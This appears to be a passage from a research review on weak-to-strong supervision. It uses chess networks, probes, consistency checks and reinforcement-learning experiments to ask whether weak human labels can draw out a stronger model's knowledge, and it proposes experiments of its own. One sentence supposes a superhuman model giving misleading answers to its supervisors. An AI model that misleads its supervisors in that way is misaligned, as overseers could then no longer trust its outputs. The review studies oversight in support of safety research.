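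Chess endgame tables supply the correct answers. A computer builds them by starting from finished games, such as checkmates, and working backwards. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position already marked as a win for them, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tables that cover every position with up to six pieces and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could have forced. With more pieces on the board, a strong program can suggest the best move but usually can't prove that it is best.

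Anderson and colleagues compared the chess endgame tables with 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the world's strongest players, who also blundered in some of these positions. Researchers therefore have both the correct answers and a record of people's moves for a large set of positions. Studies of chess networks' knowledge have mostly used other labels.

### Probes trained on human concepts

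In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from recorded games, which they labelled using formulas written by people. Some of these formulas were the ones the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to score features such as king safety, and another 116 covered simpler features, such as whether a player has both bishops.

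Many of the probes worked well. One predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of concepts, to check that the network's processing contributed to the results. A network that had never seen a human game had therefore developed features close to many human concepts. This is encouraging for weak supervision, because weak labels can only pick out a concept that the student represents in some form.

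The probe's largest errors are more informative. Among the positions where it differed most from Stockfish's score, the probe rated 12 as better for White than the score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will look further ahead. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some captures itself, and the probe seems to have picked up that information even though its training labels left it out.

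This resembles a student correcting its supervisor, but the evidence is slight. McGrath and colleagues did not check the probe's predictions against the true results of the positions, and they caution that most prediction errors probably reflect a poor probe. The formula's omission also differs from a human misconception, because Stockfish as a whole does not make the mistake.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used labels taken more directly from people. Tomlin and colleagues collected 10,000 games of Go with human comments and trained probes to predict which terms a commentator would mention, such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. The probes worked both on a network trained to imitate human players and on one trained by reinforcement learning. But even a probe that predicted the comments perfectly would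 only match the commentators. To show that human labels had elicited knowledge the commentators lacked, Tomlin and colleagues would have needed positions where the commentators were wrong.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They used AlphaZero's own search in place of human labels. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several that it rejected. They then found the simplest direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

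v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ the activity on a rejected one. Such a direction might represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as the freedom of a player's pieces.

Few of these directions represented useful concepts. The researchers kept a concept only if training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it helped that version choose the same moves as AlphaZero in new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activity from human games could describe these just as well as activity from AlphaZero's games could.

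Four grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero's line first moved it to a square where it would provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's defences, then retreated it to the good square. The grandmaster called this "clever" after seeing the analysis.

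All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines, improving by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. The sets were small, with 12 puzzles at each stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so the 6-point gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so easier puzzles or practice could account for some of the improvement. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is usually excellent but not proven best.

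The study gives optimists some evidence that people can understand knowledge that goes beyond human play. It does not test weak supervision, because people learned from the stronger system instead of supervising it. Schut and colleagues could also use AlphaZero's search to find good examples, but if a superhuman model gave misleading answers, its preferred outputs would be a poor guide to its knowledge.

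### Reading ahead inside the network

Another way to find hidden knowledge is to train a probe on correct answers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network plans ahead without search. From 900,000 puzzles with known solutions, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. A probe predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

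Leela also used this information. Inserting activity from a slightly altered position at the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to about 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

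Intervening in this way could provide separate evidence that the strong model has the capability, which is one of the conditions for a good test. The network's move alone is not enough. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so Leela might represent a winning continuation and still play something else. But Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on known solutions, so their success doesn't show that a probe trained on flawed labels would have found the same information.

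### Finding mistakes without labels

A superhuman chess engine can also make errors that an amateur could recognise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found such errors in Leela using only its outputs and the rules of chess. For example, rotating the board in a position without pawns or castling rights does not change who should win, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same.

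Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, the researchers played Leela's recommended move and had it evaluate the resulting position. In one game, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

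Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes other tests in which Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched more deeply and evaluated positions from real games, so the failure rates depend partly on the setup.

As with inconsistent forecasts, the check does not identify which of two conflicting evaluations is wrong, so it can't replace correct answers in an elicitation test. But it can show that the strong system is an unreliable source of those answers. Leela's network is even less reliable without search. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives an example where White can force checkmate in two moves. A competent player would see this, but the network alone misjudges the position.

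### Putting an engine's knowledge into words

Since 2025, researchers have also connected chess networks to language models, which brings the work closer to asking a superhuman system what it knows. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave a three-billion-parameter language model access to the internal activity of Leela's network. They first trained the connection between the two on questions that a computer could answer exactly, such as which pieces can give check.

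Next, the researchers trained the model on example explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model that plays much worse than Leela, wrote these for 15,000 positions, and the researchers removed any that contained illegal moves or mistakes. The trained model wrote fluently but still recommended poor and illegal moves. It then went through more rounds of training. In each round, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into a better explanation and learned to produce that explanation directly.

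Over seven rounds, the model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. It ended up far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote its first examples and scored 2071. Even a 400-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 0.91 points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The result shows that a language model can learn to use a chess network's knowledge, but not that a weak supervisor could have taught it to, because the chess engine Stockfish helped filter out bad moves during training.

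A good move can also come with a false explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues used language models to judge whether the explanations were fluent and coherent, which would not reliably expose false claims. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) proposes a stricter method that splits chess commentary into separate claims and checks them against the board and an engine where possible. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) instead measures how well a player can follow the strategy described. Both methods would help test whether a student's explanations report what the chess network represents.

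The table shows what guided the search for knowledge in each study. Only studies guided by labels from humans or another weak supervisor can test weak-to-strong elicitation, and they also need correct answers to score the result.

| Study | What guided the search | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Human-written formulas | Whether the probes were more accurate than the formulas |
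| Tomlin and colleagues | Human comments | Whether the probes did better than the commentators |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's own search | Whether weaker players' labels would find the concepts |
| Jenner and colleagues | Known puzzle solutions | Whether flawed solutions would work |
| Fluri and colleagues | Leela's own outputs and the rules | Which of two conflicting evaluations is right |
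| Bhaskar and colleagues | A weaker model's explanations, with mistakes filtered out | Whether the method works without the filter |

### An experiment with club players

These studies supply nearly all the parts of a more direct test, in which club players would supervise a superhuman chess network.

1. Collect positions with up to six pieces and ask club players whether the side to move can force a win. Give them plenty of time. Most of the amateur games that Anderson and colleagues studied allowed each player only three minutes, so many of the blunders in them were probably slips.
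2. Freeze a self-play network and train a linear readout of its internal activity on the players' verdicts. This is the strong student. Choose its settings using other club players' verdicts, and never the tables. Check that the network's own training did not use the tables either.
3. Train another readout of the same network on the correct answers from the tables, to provide the strong ceiling.
4. Train two more readouts on the players' verdicts, one from the raw board and one from a network with random weights. If they do as well as the student, the improvement came from smoothing out the players' slips and owed nothing to the network's knowledge of chess.
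5. Test every readout on new positions that most grandmasters misjudge, and on similar positions that they judge correctly. Score the two groups separately.

The positions that grandmasters misjudge matter because nearly all human players would misjudge them too. Without such positions, a student could beat its supervisors simply by agreeing with the better players among them. Experimenters could look for candidate positions in tournament records. If only 1% of the 880,000 decisions were blunders, there would be 8,800 to examine. But a player may know that a position is a win and still choose the wrong move, so experimenters should show the candidates to a panel of grandmasters and keep the ones that most of them misjudge.

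Separate scores would also keep random guessing from looking like recovered knowledge. Suppose club players are right about 20% of the positions that grandmasters misjudge, and the ceiling readout is right about 80%. A readout that guessed at random would score 50%, for a PGR of (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5, and would seem to have recovered half the gap. But it would also score 50% on the positions that grandmasters judge correctly, where a student that could tell wins from draws would score much higher. With 400 positions in each group, sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points.

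Optimists expect the student to come close to the ceiling even where grandmasters fail, because the network has already learned to predict who will win and the club players' labels need only pick out that prediction. Pessimists who think weak supervision depends on published human answers expect the student to fail there, because the network was not trained on any. Pessimists who worry mainly about imitation would expect it to succeed, because a self-play network was never trained to predict people.

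A success would therefore count against leakage as the explanation for weak-to-strong gains. It would go further than the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, where people could easily give the right answers. It would still be an easy case, because the network was trained to answer "who will win?" In a harder version, the question could be whether exactly one move preserves the win. The network never has to state this, and researchers could still check the answer in the tables.

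### Whether a chess network can imitate its supervisors

One objection is that this experiment leaves out the human simulator. AlphaZero has no language and no model of human opinion, so it could fail to copy its supervisors simply because it is unable to. A superhuman language model would not have that limitation, because it would have been trained on what people believe about almost everything.

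This is mostly right, but a network can reproduce a mistake without representing anyone's belief. Suppose club players assume that an extra pawn wins, although many endings with an extra pawn are draws. A readout that counts pawns would reproduce their verdicts. On the misfit account, the student reproduces whatever errors its features can express, and a chess network certainly has features related to material.

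The experiment could test this account by comparing layers. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could read Stockfish's scores for threats and material balance more accurately from some early layers than from later ones. If the players' mistakes depend on these features, readouts from those early layers should reproduce more of the mistakes.

Experimenters could also add a model of human players. The chess programs Maia and Allie learned to predict the moves of people at a given skill level, and *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) includes a similar test of how often a system predicts a human player's move. A readout could draw on both Leela's and Maia's activity, so that it had good guides to both the truth and human play.

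| What the readout can use | Optimistic reading | Pessimists concerned about leakage | Pessimists concerned about imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's activity | Right where grandmasters err | Wrong | Right |
| Leela's and Maia's activity | Right where grandmasters err | Wrong | Wrong, copies the players |

Some copying in the second row would be unsurprising, because the experimenters would have put a model of the supervisors directly into the student. They could learn more by gradually strengthening Maia's signals relative to Leela's while penalising large readout weights. That would show how prominent a model of human play has to be before the student follows it instead of the truth. It would measure imitation salience directly, though in a network far simpler than a language model.

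Experimenters could restore language to the test by using the system built by Bhaskar and colleagues, which connects a language model to Leela. They could train the connection on club players' written explanations, mistakes included, without help from Stockfish or the tables. The language model would supply some knowledge of how people talk about chess, and Leela would supply the stronger evaluations. If the system then correctly explained why a position that grandmasters call a draw is a win, weak supervision would have elicited superhuman knowledge in words, even though the system could have given the human answer instead.

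Protein and genome models would extend the test beyond games. Biology students could label which mutations they expect to disable a protein, experimenters could train a readout of a protein model on those labels, and a laboratory could then check the readout by measuring mutations that nobody had tested before. The measurements would be noisier than endgame tables and much more expensive. An experiment that confirms a model's prediction shows that the model was right, but it tests weak supervision only if training on the students' labels elicited that prediction.

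## Capabilities learned by reinforcement learning

AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its own games, and developers now train language models in a similar way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output automatically, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. The reward doesn't specify what a good solution looks like, so the model may learn methods that nobody has put into words.

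On the optimistic view, a supervisor's labels only have to point to a concept the student already has. A language model learns many such concepts from human writing, but it may not learn one when it acquires a skill through reinforcement learning. It could use the skill reliably without representing anything that matches the questions people would ask about it.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a related worry that models trained to imitate human demonstrations may miss strategies that work best for them but that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent that learned to copy those participants would check less often and might do worse. Weak labels avoid part of this problem, because a supervisor who only marks answers right or wrong leaves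 the model free to choose its method. But the supervisor still has to recognise a good answer reached by an unfamiliar method.

### Image models that learned without labels

In their AlexNet experiment, Burns and colleagues used two students that had never learned from human answers, both DINO models but with different designs. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which people have sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers froze each student, trained a linear readout of its activity on AlexNet's labels, and tested the readout on 10,000 other photographs. They also trained a second readout on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling.

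| DINO model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, but this is only partial evidence about skills learned from reward. People chose the 1,000 categories and took the photographs, usually with a recognisable object in view. A model that learns which photographs resemble each other will tend to form groups that match words like "zebra" and "teapot", so the students already had concepts that matched AlexNet's labels before they were trained on them. AlexNet had also learned the categories from correct labels, so although it misclassified some photographs, the students never needed a category that their supervisor lacked.

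### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A closer test would use a skill that a language model had learned from reward. But researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

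pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If the model solves the same problem on most attempts after RLVR, training has probably made it use an existing ability more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Models trained with RLVR beat the original models when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely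 got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Two smaller studies from 2026 also found little evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those 20 and no others. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion parameters through 13 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but probes that detected planted reasoning mistakes got no better. However, the model could solve 94.5% of the problems in 256 attempts before training, so the test left little room for new abilities to show up.

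In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is almost 100%. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, so that the model stops finding rare solutions to other problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

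This does not prove that the model learned something new. If the original model could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, it would still have a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In the run restricted to problems with no successes, every attempt the model learned from was wrong. Training could only discourage those wrong answers, so the model may already have been able to produce the right answers that emerged.

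Tasks that combine several skills provide better evidence for new abilities. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to link problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it could do each part separately.

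*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It identifies 13 features associated with reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and concludes that RLVR built them from scratch. That conclusion may be too strong, because a feature can be inactive on one set of problems and still exist in the model.

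None of this settles what longer or larger training runs can do. *What Broke & Why* notes that some methods train for many more steps on a wider range of tasks, and that their developers claim these methods expand what models can do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. AlphaZero shows that reward can produce superhuman skill without human examples, at least in a game. Language models have also solved open mathematical problems, but outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

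### Rewards assigned at random

If a model improves when its rewards contain no information about which answers are right, the rewards cannot have taught it the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model reasoned by writing code, which it could not run, on 65% of problems. Training with uninformative rewards raised this to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

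Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that test problems had leaked into the pretraining data. They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, while correct rewards raised the model's performance above its original ceiling. The researchers also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format, much as a stray space had distorted earlier results on unsupervised elicitation.

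Leakage may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that the model's strength also matters, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations and concludes that the question is open.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to measure what a model is ready to do. They took pretraining checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained each one on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

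| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

Random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points soon after pretraining, when the developers had begun training the model on more carefully chosen text. But four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain, and at some later checkpoints random rewards made the model worse on average. Someone without the correct answers could not have picked out the successful runs. Still, the model could not have memorised the answers, because the problems were new.

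The study also shows that a model's test score before training is a poor predictor of the performance that training can elicit. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

### What the dispute means for weak supervision

If RLVR mainly leads models to use their existing abilities more often, optimists can expect weak supervision to work about as well on these models as on other pretrained models. Whatever the weak labels need to elicit would already have been in the model before RLVR. But pessimists could reply that success would be little evidence that weak supervision can elicit superhuman knowledge, because nearly everything the model knew would still have come from human text.

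If RLVR adds abilities, optimists expect weak labels to bring those out too, while pessimists expect weak labels to bring out mainly the abilities that people had already written about.

Experimenters cannot tell from pass@k alone which situation they are in. It measures whether the original model could produce a solution, not whether any person already had. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts may have combined known steps in a way that appears nowhere in its training text. Rare abilities may also be hard to bring out. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) argues that models fail to learn from some problems even when they are sometimes rewarded for solving them. A high pass@k can therefore overstate how much a supervisor could elicit.

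### Weak supervision of reasoning models

Some researchers have applied weak supervision to models that reason step by step or act over several turns. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned strong models on sequences of actions taken by weaker ones, including failed attempts, and report substantial improvements. Redwood Research's worry about demonstrations applies here because these sequences show the strong model how to act. A strong model might do better with a method the weak model never tried.

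*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with few examples, with rewards that were sometimes wrong, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. The models that did well on new problems improved gradually over a long period, while others quickly earned nearly the maximum reward by memorising. The best predictor of success was whether, before this training, the steps in a model's reasoning supported its answers. A small Llama model failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it more pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuned it on written reasoning. This gives pessimists some support, because weak rewards worked only after the model had been trained on the kind of reasoning it needed.

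*SwS* (2025) comes closer to testing a student that already has the skill. After an initial round of training, a Qwen student improved further when trained on new mathematics problems with answers from a generally weaker teacher. But the teacher specialised in mathematics, and the paper acknowledges that such a teacher may be better than the student in some areas. The method also filtered out problems on which the student rarely gave the teacher's answer, which removed many of the teacher's mistakes but would have kept any that the student shared.

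None of these studies compares how well weak labels work on the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

### An experiment over successive checkpoints

Researchers could make that comparison with an invented board game.

1. Invent a game that no training text discusses and that is small enough for a program to solve every position. Train a pretrained language model to play it by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for good results, and save checkpoints along the way.
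2. Teach the rules to a group of people and show them positions. Ask whether the player to move will win quickly, win slowly, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly. Suppose they are right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.
3. From each checkpoint, train a student on the people's answers and a ceiling model on the correct ones. Let both models reason before they answer, and reward them only when the final answer matches the label.
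4. Keep an untrained copy of each checkpoint, as in the forecasting test. Train another copy with random rewards, to show how much it would have improved without any information from the labels.
5. Test all the copies on new positions.

The labels are deliberately about something other than what the model was rewarded for. If people labelled the best move, a model that had learned to play well could probably identify it before seeing any labels, leaving little to elicit.

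Suppose the first and last checkpoints give these results.

| Checkpoint | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35% | 47% | 50% | 0.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 80% | 0.47 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ceiling by 30 points but the student's score by only 9. The weak labels therefore recovered 30% of the added ability, compared with 80% of the original gap. If they had recovered 80% of both, the student would have scored 71%.

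The image experiment produced almost the same pattern without any reinforcement learning, so the pattern is not good evidence that abilities learned from reward are harder to elicit. The ceiling for the better DINO model was 11.2 points higher than for the other, but the student built from it scored only 3.5 points higher, about 31% of the difference. PGR also fell on chess puzzles as students got larger. One possible reason is that the supervisor's labels contain the same amount of information however capable the student is, so a more capable student may have more ability that the labels don't elicit.

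### Controlling for the wider gap

Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching the same pretrained model the game from worked solutions instead of rewards. People who had studied the solving program's results would write the solutions in ordinary language, and training would continue until this control model's ceiling also reached 80%. Yue and colleagues found that a model's pass@k rose well above its original level after training on a stronger model's written reasoning, so imitation can add the kind of ability the control needs. The researchers would then train a student from the control model with the same weak labels as before.

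| Student taught from worked solutions | Student taught by reward | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | The wider gap explains the fall in PGR |
| 71% | 56% | Abilities learned from reward are harder to elicit |
| 71% | 71% | Abilities learned from reward are as easy to elicit as those learned from people |

Pessimists who think weak supervision depends on human text would expect the second result. The first would be compatible with the worry about imitation. People new to the game might assume that the side with more pieces is winning. Both models would know that assumption from reading about other games, so both students might copy it. The researchers would need to separately score positions where the assumption fails.

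With 1,000 test positions, sampling error in the difference between the two students would be about 2 points, so a 15-point difference would be clear. Differences between training runs could be much larger than the sampling error, as they were in the study by Mao and colleagues, so each condition would need several runs.

Human solutions might not bring the control model to 80%, especially if people would not think of the best way to play. The researchers could then compare the two models at an earlier stage, for example when both had a ceiling of 65%. They could also train a third model on solutions written by the model that had learned from reward. If the third model's student also scored 56%, the problem would probably be the unfamiliar method and not the use of rewards.

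The same experiment could help with the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds. Before training, the original model could play each winning test position 256 times against a perfect opponent. Pass@k, which checks whether any of k attempts is correct, would be useless on the four-option question because 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Researchers would then score the final student separately on positions the original model had sometimes won and positions it had never won. If weak labels worked on the first group and failed on the second, the optimistic reading would hold for abilities that training makes more frequent but not for those it seems to add.
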